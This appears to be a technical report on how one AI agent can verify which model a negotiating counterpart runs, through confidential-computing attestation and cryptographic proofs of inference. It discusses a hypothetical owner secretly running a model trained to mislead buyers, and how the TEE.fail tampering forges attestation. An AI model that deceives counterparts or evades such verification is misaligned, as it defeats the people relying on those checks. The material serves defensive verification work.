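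But neither customer could verify how the host had set up the switches. As of May 2026, a customer could check the enclave's quote, the GPU reports, the confidential mode and the apparent health of the connections, but not the Fabric Manager program, its settings or the routing tables that determine where the data goes. Encryption should limit what a misdirected connection reveals, but the customer still has to trust the operator to route the data correctly. Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing company Phala, suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own enclave and signing the routing tables.

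Qwen2.5-32B fits on a single H100, so B can avoid the problem by running it on one, and A can insist that B does so. The provider of a model with 400 billion weights usually doesn't have this option.

### Who offers attested inference in late 2026

On 16 September 2026, Cohere began selling an attested, encrypted version of Model Vault, its single-customer hosting product. According to Cohere's *Supported models*, the service runs Cohere's own models and some open ones, each on one H100 in confidential mode.

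The checking procedure depends on the processor. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that on AMD machines, a proxy on the customer's side sends a fresh nonce and examines the processor's evidence itself, relying on an NVIDIA service only for the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service examines the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy then checks. The proxy provides the protection by refusing to connect if any check fails. The web application also displays a verification badge, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* calls it informational.

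Customers also need to be able to inspect the software. Cohere's documentation describes its code as open source and reproducibly built, but Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reported on launch day that Cohere had not yet opened the full serving stack but planned to. A customer should try to rebuild the image before relying on its measurement.

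According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Anthropic published a technical design for confidential inference in 2025. OpenAI has advertised for engineers to build private inference on enclaves, which shows that it is working on the technology but not that customers can use it. Providers that want to run their own service can start from *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype that combines Intel and NVIDIA attestation with a verifiable log of the software.

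These services mainly promise customers that nobody will read their data, so the evidence goes to the customer. In the negotiation, the customer is B's owner, and A is an outsider. Cohere attaches an attestation certificate to every response, which the customer can keep as a record. B could forward that certificate to A, but A would still need the reference values and some assurance that the certificate belongs to the message it received.

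## What hardware attestation costs and whom it requires one to trust

Attestation's main drawback is that it slows Agent B down. In confidential mode, its server encrypts everything that passes between the GPU and the processor's enclave. If the model is spread over several GPUs, the server usually encrypts the links between them too.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the performance loss on a server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA B200s. Each workload ran twice on the same GPUs and disks, once inside a confidential machine and once outside. With well-configured software, the server lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second. With standard or badly configured software, it lost 30 to 40%. Training lost 10 to 13%.

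Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from a low figure. The closest comparison is the study by Yin and Wang, which found losses of 13 to 27% on the related B300. Yin and Wang also work in the industry, for Phala, which sells confidential GPU hosting.

| Workload | Software | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one B200 | SGLang (an open-source serving program) as released | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
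| Quantized Qwen2.5-72B on one B200 | SGLang with patches | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) on four B200s | SGLang with patches | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s | SGLang with patches | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 | vLLM as released | 13%, or 26% in a test that left out start-up | Yin and Wang |
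| Qwen3.6-27B on one H200 | vLLM as released | 11% | Yin and Wang |

The last row is closest to B's case, because the H200 is from the same generation as B's H100 and the model is only slightly smaller than Qwen2.5-32B. B should therefore expect to lose roughly a tenth of its throughput with ordinary vLLM. On the H200, a small patch raised throughput in confidential mode by 6 to 7%.

### Where the speed goes

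Nearly all of the performance loss comes from communication. The GPU's arithmetic barely slows down; Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed.

Some of the slowdown comes from encrypting the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that this adds about 12 microseconds to each command. vLLM sends about 185 commands for every step, in which each conversation on the server gains one token, so encryption adds about 2.3 milliseconds per step. With eight conversations at once, a step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Larger batches spread the delay over more customers. A server can also record the commands for a whole step and submit them together, which cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.4 to 1.04 in a synthetic test.

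A related delay occurs at the end of each step, when the processor copies the new tokens from the GPU. Normally, the GPU begins the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the copy holds up the program that schedules the work, so the GPU sits idle. This caused the large loss with Qwen3-8B. With 64 requests at once, the time per token rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds, so a 512-token message would take about 4.2 seconds instead of 2.8. Moving the copy to a separate thread removed almost all of the delay.

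The other source of overhead is encrypted traffic between GPUs. When a server splits each layer of a model across several GPUs, they have to exchange partial results at every layer, and encryption reduces the bandwidth of their connections by 10 to 18%. Software can reduce the traffic but cannot remove this overhead. Most of the overhead arises while the model reads its input, so the percentage is lower for longer replies. On eight GPUs, with 1,024 tokens of input, it fell from 14% for 256-token replies to 1% for 2,048-token replies. Training has a higher overhead because it exchanges far more data. B avoids this overhead by running Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU.

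The two teams disagree about what slows vLLM on a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to the delay on each command. Yin and Wang concluded that command overhead did not explain the slowdown they measured, and traced it to small data copies that each require a fixed set-up time. Both teams found that software designed to overlap copying with computation performs poorly in confidential mode, and both recovered speed by changing that software.

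How much of the lost speed a provider can recover is less certain. Yin and Wang closed 57% of the gap in one B300 test by changing a single vLLM setting. They write in their abstract that a 30-line patch closes up to 92% of it under heavy load, but their measurements do not support that. The patch raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 without confidential mode, which closes about half the gap. The 92% figure matches the patched server's speed as a share of normal speed. Asad and Grunseid did better, but with modifications that the standard serving programs did not yet include in June 2026. A provider that installs an ordinary release should plan for the higher overhead figures until it runs its own test.

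### What the speed tests leave out

Starting the server also takes longer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with vLLM's default loader. Its files are about as large as Qwen2.5-32B's, so B might wait nearly five minutes after every restart. A loader they redesigned for confidential mode took 8.4 seconds.

Operators also lose some tools and features. Confidential mode disables detailed timing of GPU programs because precise timings could leak secrets, so slow software is harder to diagnose. It also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, which is awkward for services that spread one model over several servers. The mode doesn't increase power consumption and takes only 700 megabytes of a B200's memory.

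Agent A's costs are mostly labour. Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows how to verify a machine in Google's cloud with free tools. The verifier downloads Intel's certificates and revocation lists, Google's signed firmware values and a record of the host machine, and compares them with the quote. The computation is trivial. The labour goes into reading and rebuilding the software image, and doing so again after each update. A small firm would probably pay an auditor or rely on one that other buyers also use.

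Attestation also requires a provider to use chips that support it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a single server or accelerator without an enclave breaks the protection for the whole system. Providers often serve models on a mixture of rented hardware, so some could attest to only part of their service. The paper cites an added delay of 10 to 20% and says that most inference runs without confidential computing because of such delays.

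### Whom agent A has to trust

In place of B's word, A relies on these parties and parts:

| Party or part | What A relies on it for | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers: Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU | Hardware that isolates the enclave and measures its software correctly | A design flaw lets the host interfere with the enclave. |
| Signing keys: those in the chips and the makers' root keys | Signatures that only a genuine chip can produce | Somebody who obtains a key signs a false list of software. |
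| Firmware and drivers | Correct measurements and a working confidential mode | A bug or back door lies beneath everything that A has inspected. |
| Certificate and verification services | Current lists of revoked certificates and acceptable versions | An outdated or false answer lets a compromised machine pass. |
| Whoever wrote and reviewed the software image | A program that loads the right weights and returns that model's replies | The reviewer misses code that forwards messages to another model. |
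| Cloud operator | Honest start-up settings and, with several GPUs, correct routing between them | The operator uses a part of the set-up that the attestation doesn't cover. |
| Whoever has physical custody of the server | Leaving the running machine alone | The custodian tampers with the hardware and defeats the protections above. |

NVIDIA fills every role for the GPU, from chip designer to certificate service. Using another company's attestation service does not necessarily reduce this dependence. Intel's service, for example, checks the processor's quote itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns NVIDIA's answer. Outsiders also cannot read the source code of most of the GPU's software. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that the driver's kernel module was the only open-source component.

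Cloud operators supply closed code as well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the largest operators. The essay's author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves. Google signs the firmware that its confidential machines start with, but publishes neither its source code nor a way to rebuild it. A verifier can confirm that a machine runs Google's firmware, but not what that firmware does. The host also supplies configuration tables to the machine at start-up, and Google publishes no signed reference values for them. Microsoft has published the source of the layer it places beneath a customer's enclave, but outsiders cannot match that source to the running program.

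Some weaknesses threaten secrecy more than proof of which model ran. Researchers say that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from confidential machines. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that software inside the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's programming guidance. If B's software doesn't follow it, the host might learn the seller's lowest price, but that wouldn't let B run a different model unnoticed.

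### Why custody matters most

Of the parties in the table, the custodian is the most likely to have a stake in the deal. B's owner gains if B misleads A about a delivery of supplies, while Intel and NVIDIA do not, and B's owner may keep the server in its own office. The party being checked would then have unsupervised access to the machine that produces the evidence.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel and AMD encrypt the memory of their server enclaves to defend against passive physical attacks, such as removing memory chips and trying to read them. Both companies exclude active tampering with a running machine from their threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to withstand. An attestation identifies a genuine chip and its software but not the building it is in, so an attestation from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from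 a garage.

The GPU also needs physical protection. Jain and colleagues note that confidential mode controls access to the GPU's memory but does not encrypt the contents, because encryption would slow every calculation. This helps explain why the arithmetic runs at almost full speed, but it also means that somebody with physical access might read the weights directly. A company with secret weights therefore has to care who holds its GPUs.

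### What TEE.fail showed

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed in *TEE.fail* that such tampering is affordable. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000. They took attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, then got GPU workloads to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any enclave. They also extracted secret keys from software inside an AMD enclave.

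If B's owner did the same, A could no longer rely on its checks. The owner could sign a quote that contains A's fresh nonce, the approved image and the correct digest of Qwen2.5-32B, while the server ran a model trained to mislead buyers. The certificates would be genuine and the firmware versions would be current. Intel could revoke the compromised machine's certificate, but only after somebody had discovered the compromise.

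The attack needs physical access, skill and control of the server's operating system. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. B's owner would have little reason to attempt it for a single order of office supplies, but an owner whose agent closes thousands of deals from the same server could spread the cost over all of them.

The manufacturers did not treat the result as a defect to fix. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations, according to The Hacker News. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change how existing processors encrypt memory, and they expect the weakness to remain for the foreseeable future. Software can add some protection, but it would probably make processing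 much slower.

Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what their enclaves protect against, but the security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to cover. Chuang and colleagues note that the makers of server enclaves assume a data centre whose operator guards the hardware, while many applications use enclaves so that users need not trust the operator. The manufacturers had stated their exclusion before the attack, so they did not break a written promise. But A wants evidence that holds against B's owner, and if the owner has the machine, the manufacturers have excluded the case that A cares about most.

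In practice, networks have responded by checking where the machine is. According to the Ritual author's essay, every blockchain network that published a response already restricted who could run a server or began to. Phala, whose software the researchers attacked, now advertises lists of approved processors in verified data centres.

### Proof of Cloud and whose word it relies on

Proof of Cloud is evidence that an enclave runs on a machine in a known data centre. The term refers to both a technical design and a separate alliance of companies, and cloud operators and Intel have their own versions. In each case, someone other than B vouches for the machine's location or owner.

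The design by Rezabek and colleagues uses a second security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), which records hashes of a server's start-up software and signs them. The cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate. A verifier requests quotes from the enclave and the TPM together. Some start-up measurements appear in both quotes, so the verifier can check that they match.

B's owner could try to cheat by running the enclave at home and borrowing a TPM quote from an honest cloud machine. Comparing the measurements would reveal this if the two machines had started different software, but not if they had started the same software. For customers who rent a whole physical server, the design therefore links the two quotes by having the enclave's quote include a hash of the key that signs the TPM evidence. The hardware unlocks that key only if the server started with the expected software.

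For an ordinary rented virtual machine, the cloud provider runs a software version of the TPM and issues its certificate, so the evidence depends on the provider's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues accept this because a provider caught attacking its own customers' machines would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. They also assume nobody tampered with the server before it reached the data centre. Their prototype runs on Intel machines in Google's cloud. The design doesn't work on AMD machines because AMD's current quotes don't cover enough of what happens after launch.

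Google now offers a simpler check. Each Intel quote comes with a certificate that contains an identifier for the physical processor. Google publishes a registry of the identifiers in its data centres, with each machine's location and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. If B's owner stole a key from a server at home, the certificate for that key would carry the home server's identifier, and A would not find it in the registry. Flashbots, a company that builds blockchain software, has added the lookup to its attestation library. The company notes that the check works only for Google's cloud and would prefer a method that any host could adopt.

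Google's quotes also contain a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number. If B gives A these details, A can compute the hash and compare it with the one in the quote. A match ties the quote to one virtual machine, so B cannot present evidence from someone else's.

Microsoft and Amazon also vouch for machines in their own clouds. Microsoft's certificates show that a virtual machine runs in Azure. Amazon's Nitro system puts the measurement and the statement of origin in one document with one signature, which makes the document easy to check. But Nitro lacks the encrypted memory of an Intel or AMD enclave, and A would be trusting Amazon for the whole result.

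For other hosts, Intel proposes the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft standard by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (July 2026), specifies the format. The signer is the owner, a cloud provider or a company that manages servers, not Intel. B's owner could truthfully sign for the server in its own office, and A would learn from this that the wrong party has custody. A therefore has to decide which signers to accept.

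An endorsement can also become outdated. The draft requires an expiry date but has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement early, and Intel's software for creating endorsements gives them a default lifetime of five years. A host could sell or move a server long before then. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes. The tools are still at an early stage. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a forum post by Benny_Intel, announced a first version that extracts the machine identities needed for an endorsement.

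The Proof of Cloud Alliance uses human witnesses and maintains its own database of approved hardware. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes the alliance's first ceremony, in which participants checked five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. They sent random challenges, verified the attestation quotes as they arrived and compared hashes of the results. The participants included zkVerify, Phala's co-founders and the chief executive of Secret Network.

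Here A would have to trust the alliance, whose members have a stake in the outcome. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Phala, Secret Network, Automata, Oasis and Flashbots as members, all of which sell or depend on enclaves. A false approval by one member would also damage the others' reputations, so they have some reason to watch one another. But a witness can only confirm where a machine was on the day of the ceremony. Phala advertises immediate detection and revocation of relocated hardware, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a less finished system in which human witnessing is the only working level, continuous monitoring is still to come, and there is no registry that outsiders can search.

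### What this means for the deal with B

Before it examines a quote, A should ask who owns the server and who can open it. If B rents a virtual machine from Google, A can look up the processor and then rely on Google's guards and staff. According to the essay, tampering with hardware there would involve several people and leave traces. Dionna Glaze, an engineer who worked on Google's firmware disclosures before moving to Apple, adds in the same essay that one whistleblower could destroy the business. These are reasonable grounds for trust when the cloud company has no interest in who wins the negotiation.

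If the server is in the owner's office, an attestation would still reveal an honest mistake, such as loading the base model instead of the Instruct version, and would stop a remote intruder from swapping the weights unnoticed. It offers little protection against an owner who is willing to tamper with the machine.

The remaining case is a hosting company that sells B access to "Qwen2.5-32B" and runs it on its own hardware. If A suspects the host of substituting a cheaper model, an endorsement signed by the host would confirm only that the host has custody of the machine. A would need a statement from a data centre that the host doesn't control, or evidence that doesn't depend on who holds the machine.

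## How a cryptographic proof of inference is made and checked

A proof of inference does not depend on who holds the machine. B's owner can compute it in the office on any hardware, because agent A checks the numbers in the proof and not the computer they came from. Sable, the system that Solberg built for models such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, works in five steps:

1. A conversion program rewrites the model in whole numbers, so that every step has exactly one correct result.
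2. Whoever publishes the converted model commits to its weights.
3. B runs the model on the input and commits to the intermediate values.
4. B proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
5. B uses the Fiat–Shamir method to compress the questions and answers of step 4 into a single file.

A never repeats the whole computation. It tests random combinations of the numbers, and one wrong number anywhere almost always spoils them.

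### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

An integer model stores each number as a whole-number multiple of a small unit. A weight of 0.37, in units of 1/128, becomes 47. An input of 1.9, in units of 1/32, becomes 61. Their product is 2,867 in units of 1/4,096, or about 0.700. The exact answer is 0.703, so rounding loses some accuracy, but every computer that multiplies 47 by 61 gets 2,867.

In Sable, the weights and the inputs to most matrix multiplications are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and the running values that pass between layers have 24 bits. The unit never changes in the middle of a sum, so the program adds the products exactly and rounds once at the end. Solberg's definition also specifies details that ordinary software leaves open, such as rounding halves up and choosing the lower-numbered token when two tie for the highest score.

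Eight bits leave little room for outliers, and language models produce some very large values. The conversion program first applies a fixed rotation to the model's internal values, which spreads the outliers over many positions without changing what the original model computes. It then chooses units by running the model on 1,024 tokens of technical text. Finally, it tries every token in the vocabulary in the first position, because some tokens produce exceptionally large values there.

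A few inputs could still push a value out of its permitted range. The integer function is undefined for these inputs, so an honest B has to abort. If the weights are public, A can run the integer model and confirm that a value went out of range.

### Sumcheck

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and A can check it with sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s. The protocol works in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Larger numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so with p = 97, 100 becomes 3.

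B claims that a polynomial g with n variables adds up to c when each variable takes the values 0 and 1:

Σ g(x₁, …, xₙ) = c, summed over all x₁, …, xₙ in {0, 1}

There are 2ⁿ terms, too many for A to add. Instead, B sums g over every variable except the first and sends A the result, a polynomial g₁ in that variable. A checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c, picks a random field element r₁ and sends it to B. B must now show that the sum over the remaining variables, with the first set to r₁, equals g₁(r₁). They treat the second variable the same way, and after n rounds A has only one value left to check, g(r₁, …, rₙ).

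The soundness error is the probability that a false statement passes. For sumcheck it is at most nd/|F|, where d is the highest power of any variable in g and |F| is the number of elements in the field.

Here is the smallest useful case, with p = 97. B claims that M × N = T:

```
M = | 1  2 |     N = | 5  6 |     T = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

In a language model, M would hold a layer's inputs and N its weights. A picks a random row and a random column, say row 2 and column 3, counting from 0. The matrices don't have that row or column, so A extends them using the rule that row r is (1 − r) times the first row plus r times the second. Row 2 of M is then −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6). By the same rule, column 3 of N is (8, 10), and the entry of T at row 2, column 3 is 100, which is 3 in this field.

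If B's claim is true, 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must also equal 3. To put this in sumcheck form, B writes the two products as values of one polynomial:

g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 2k² + 18k + 40

B sends g, and A checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, which wraps to 3. A then picks a random k, say 10, where g is 420, which wraps to 32. Extending the pair (5, 6) to position 10 gives 15, and extending (8, 10) gives 28. Their product is also 420, so A accepts.

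Now suppose B changes the 50 in T to 51. The entry at row 2, column 3 becomes 106, which reduces to 9. The true polynomial's values at 0 and 1 still add up to 3, so B has to send a false polynomial. Its best choice is one that equals the true polynomial at two values of k, such as 27k² + 87k + 93. This passes the first check, because g(0) + g(1) is 9. But at k = 10 it gives 74, while 15 × 28 is still 32, so A rejects the claim.

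B's false claim would have gone undetected if A had picked k = 2 or k = 3, where the two polynomials have the same value. The chance of this is 2 in 97, which matches the formula for n = 1 and d = 2. The claim would also have gone undetected if A had picked row 0 or column 0, which the altered entry does not affect. B's total chance of going undetected is therefore about 4%, which is far too high. Sable draws its random numbers for this step from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, and the chance that a false claim passes any one round is about 1 in 10³⁶.

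Sumcheck saves no work on a 2 × 2 matrix, but it does on large ones. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while proving the product is correct takes B a few million. The exchange with A has only ten rounds.

Sable applies sumcheck to the layers in reverse order, starting from a claim about the scores of the chosen tokens. At each layer, sumcheck turns a claim about the layer's output into claims about its input and its weights. The input is the previous layer's output, so the process repeats until it reaches the tokens of the prompt, which A knows. This leaves claims about weights and intermediate values at random positions, like the 15 and 28 in the example.

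### Committing to a table of numbers

In the example, A worked out 15 and 28 from the matrices. It can't do that with 32 billion weights, and it can't trust B to report the values. A polynomial commitment solves this by having B first publish a short value that fixes a whole table of numbers. A then names a random position, and B supplies the value there, using the rule above to extend the table, with a proof that it comes from the committed table. B has to commit first because if it knew the position in advance, it could make up a table to fit.

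Sable first stretches each column of numbers to twice its length with an error-correcting code. For instance, the column (3, 5) could stand for the line 3 + 5X, whose values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 8, 13 and 18. The column (3, 6) gives 3, 9, 15 and 21. Two different lines meet at most once, so changing even one number in the column changes at least three of the four stretched values. Long columns that differ anywhere also differ in more than half of their stretched values, so A can detect tampering by checking a modest number of random positions.

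B puts the stretched columns into a hash tree and publishes the hashes near the top. To prove an entry, B folds the column in half using a random number from A, then keeps folding the result until one number is left. Each fold uses the rule that turned 5 and 6 into 15. A opens 153 random positions, checks them against the hash tree, and checks that each fold follows from the one before.

The publisher commits to the weights once per release, but B has to commit to new intermediate values for every proof. A text of 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion of these values, or several terabytes, which is more than any graphics processor can hold. Sable therefore runs the model forwards one layer at a time, commits to each layer's values, and then keeps only those at the layer boundaries. When it works backwards through the proof, it recomputes each layer from the stored boundary values.

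### Lookup tables for softmax and other steps

Some steps of a model are neither additions nor multiplications. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes a way to prove a model's inference layer by layer, lists softmax among the operations that have no direct form in field arithmetic. Softmax turns a row of scores into shares that add up to 100%, and these shares set how much attention the model gives each earlier token.

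The remedy is to publish a table of permitted inputs and outputs, then prove that every pair B used is a row of that table. Suppose four earlier tokens have scores of 9, 8, 8 and 6. Softmax takes each score's distance below the highest, here 0, 1, 1 and 3, and applies an exponential. A four-row table is enough:

| Distance below the top score | Output: 8 × e^(−distance), rounded | Times B uses this row |
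|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs are 8, 3, 3 and 0. They add up to 14, so the first token gets 8/14 of the attention, or 57%, compared with the exact figure of 56%. The last token gets nothing instead of 3% because the table is so coarse.

A could look up four pairs by hand, but a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups. LogUp, the method that Solberg uses, checks them together. A picks a random β and merges each pair into a single number, input + β × output. It then picks a random Z and checks this equation:

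Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

The left side has one fraction for each merged pair aᵢ that B used. The right side has one for each merged table row v, multiplied by m(v), the number of times B says it used that row.

With p = 97, β = 10 and Z = 50, the four rows merge into 80, 31, 12 and 3, and their fractions are 42, 46, 23 and 64. The second fraction is 1/19, which equals 46 because 19 × 46 = 874, which wraps to 1. Both sides add up to 42 + 2 × 46 + 64 = 198, which wraps to 4.

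Suppose B inflates the attention on one token by using the pair (1, 5) instead of (1, 3). The pair merges into 51, whose fraction is −1, or 96 mod 97. The left side becomes 42 + 46 + 96 + 64 = 248, which is 54 mod 97, but the right side is still 4, so the check fails. B can't adjust the counts to fit, because it has to commit to them before A picks β and Z.

B could also lie about the top score, which would shift every distance. Sable requires B to show that the claimed top score belongs to one of the tokens. No other token can have a higher score, because its distance would be negative and the table has no row for negative distances.

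LogUp has its own weakness in a small field. If B used the false pair 97 times, its fractions would add up to 97/(Z − a), which is 0 modulo 97, so the false pair would not affect the sum. Sable's basic field has about 2.1 billion elements, but a proof for 16,384 tokens needs about 720 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, just over a billion, each with its own counts.

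### When numbers wrap around

Rounding is risky for the same reason. An integer model repeatedly divides by powers of two and rounds the result. To prove that 21/8 rounds to 3, B shows that 21 + 4 − 8 × 3 = 1 lies between 0 and 7. This range check is itself a lookup in a list of small numbers. Among ordinary whole numbers, only 3 passes the check.

With p = 97, however, B could also pass the check by claiming that 21/8 rounds to 15, because 21 + 4 − 8 × 15 = −95, which wraps around to 2. A second range check, which requires the rounded result itself to be small, excludes this false answer.

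Sable's prime is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or 2,130,706,433. Solberg chose a small prime because its field elements fit in one machine word, which makes the arithmetic fast. But values inside the model come close to the prime. A sum in a linear layer can approach 2²⁹, and the total that softmax divides by can reach 2³⁰.

Solberg gives an example from the normalization step, which rescales a row of values according to its sum of squares. If the sum is small, the program first multiplies it by a power of two to make full use of a lookup table. A sum of 130,050 is too large to be multiplied this way. But 130,050 × 2¹⁴ is p + 32,767, which wraps around to 32,767, a valid table entry, so B could have rescaled the row by the wrong amount. An extra range check on the original sum prevents this.

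During development, before Solberg added a similar check to another step, a random search found wrong values that passed. Sable's tests now include those forgeries. Solberg also proves that, with all the range checks in place, each equation holds in the field only if it holds for ordinary whole numbers.

Other designs use larger fields. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proves a small language model's inference in a field so large that one element can hold any intermediate value. Using a larger field avoids most of these problems, but each multiplication takes more computation.

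### Proving a whole reply in one pass

A model writes one token at a time, but B can cover the whole text with one proof because it has the finished text before it starts proving.

Suppose B's reply begins "We can deliver". B feeds the prompt and the reply through the model together. At the last token of the prompt, the model produces scores for the next token, and B proves that "We" has the highest score. B then proves the same for "can" at "We", and for "deliver" at "can". The scores at each position don't depend on later tokens, so they are the same as when the model first wrote the text. If each token has the highest score given everything before it, the whole reply is what the model would have written. Changing one word makes the check fail at the position just before it.

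For a prompt of P tokens and a reply of G tokens, the proof covers one run over P + G − 1 positions, because the last generated token is never an input to the model. At each position in the reply, B shows that the chosen token scored at least as high as every other token in Qwen's table of 152,064 entries. The proof also covers the stopping rule.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) relies on the same idea. According to the paper, encoding the generation process itself would need either a set of equations that grows with the square of the text's length or a computationally intensive model of computer memory. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) extends the idea to an agent's finished transcript.

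In the negotiation, B can send a message immediately and prove it afterwards. Proving it with Sable takes a minute or two. But Sable defines a reply as one unbroken run of tokens after a prompt, and A's messages interrupt B's, so B needs a separate proof for each message that A wants covered. Each proof treats the conversation before that message as the prompt.

### Proving a random choice

If B insists on sampling instead of greedy decoding, it also has to prove that it followed the agreed random seed. Sable turns the scores into whole-number weights. If three candidate tokens have weights of 8, 3 and 3, for a total of 14, the first occupies the numbers 0 to 7, the second 8 to 10 and the third 11 to 13.

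For each position, both sides hash the seed with the position's number to get a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is 0.6, then 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, which Sable rounds down to 8, so the model has to write the second token. A can compute the fraction itself, and B uses more range checks to prove the multiplication and the comparison.

Including sampling this way adds almost nothing to the proof. In a test by Solberg with 16 generated tokens, it added only 304 lookups to the proof's 108 billion. The method does change the model slightly, because any token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely token gets a weight of zero and can never appear.

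### From a conversation to a file

In the examples, A picked each random number after B had committed to its answer. Doing this live would be tedious, since a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens uses about 506,000 random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces A's choices with a hash function. B hashes everything it would have sent so far and uses the result as the next random number. B can't know that number before fixing its earlier answers, and if it changes an answer, every later number changes.

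The hash starts with the statement being proved, which consists of the weight commitment, the settings, the prompt and the reply, so a proof of one message doesn't work for another. Anyone with the file and the full text, including an auditor who hears about the disputed penalty months later, can recompute the hashes and check the proof.

The drawback is that B can now make repeated attempts to cheat in private. With the 2-in-97 chance from the matrix example, B would need only about 50 attempts, on average, varying its messages until a hash let the false claim through. In a live exchange, A would have stopped after far fewer failures. The chance that a false claim passes must therefore be small enough to withstand as many attempts as any computer could make. Solberg puts this chance at about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt for Sable. A cheat who computed 2⁶⁰ hashes would succeed with a probability below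 one in ten trillion. Part of this security comes from a puzzle that B must solve, using about a billion hashes, each time it wants a new choice of the 153 positions.

To check the file, A first compares its statement with the agreed text, settings and commitments. A proof made with another model fails at this step, before A has done any heavy computation. A's software then recomputes the hashes and checks each round of sumcheck, each lookup total and each opened position. This takes under a minute on one processor core, and A doesn't need the weights.

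### Keeping the weights secret

The matrix example also shows how a proof can leak private data. The number 28 is the sum of the four entries of N, each multiplied by a number A knows, so A learns one equation in four unknowns. A handful of proofs with different random numbers would usually reveal all of N. Sable gradually leaks a model's weights for a similar reason, so Solberg recommends it only for models with open weights.

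A zero-knowledge system adds random masks to the commitments and to the messages B sends. The masks hide the individual values, but the equations still hold. *zkGPT* and FlashProve both hide the weights in this way. *NanoZK* also hides the intermediate values and, if the user wishes, the input. It hides them only from the verifier and outside auditors, and the provider still reads the prompt.

Qwen's weights are public, so leaking them would not hurt B. But a Sable proof also reveals values from inside the run, so it is unsuitable when the instructions contain the seller's lowest price. In that case, B needs a system built for hidden prompts, such as Song's.

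Song points out a leak that masking doesn't stop. If a provider serves the ordinary floating-point model and later tries to prove the reply with an integer version, the two sometimes disagree on long texts, and then even an honest provider can't produce a proof. Whether they disagree depends on the hidden values inside the model, so each failure gives the customer a little information about those values. According to Song, any failure rate above zero from this cause becomes exploitable with enough requests. Serving the integer model, as Sable requires, removes the mismatch, though a failure on one of the rare undefined inputs would still be visible.

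### What agent A still has to trust

A no longer depends on Intel, NVIDIA or whoever holds the server, but still depends on some cryptography. Sable's security assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 or BLAKE3 hash, and that the hashes that replace A's choices behave like random numbers. The argument that derives the error of 2⁻¹⁰³ from these assumptions also has to be right. Solberg says that one step, about the folded columns, combines known theorems in a way that no published theorem exactly covers. The error in that step has a wide margin, but a flaw in the reasoning would matter more than the margin.

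A also has to trust the program that checks the proof. If its programmer left out the second range check in the rounding example, B could claim that 21/8 rounds to 15 and A would accept it. A doesn't have to trust B's software, because if the checks are sound, a bug there can only produce a proof that fails.

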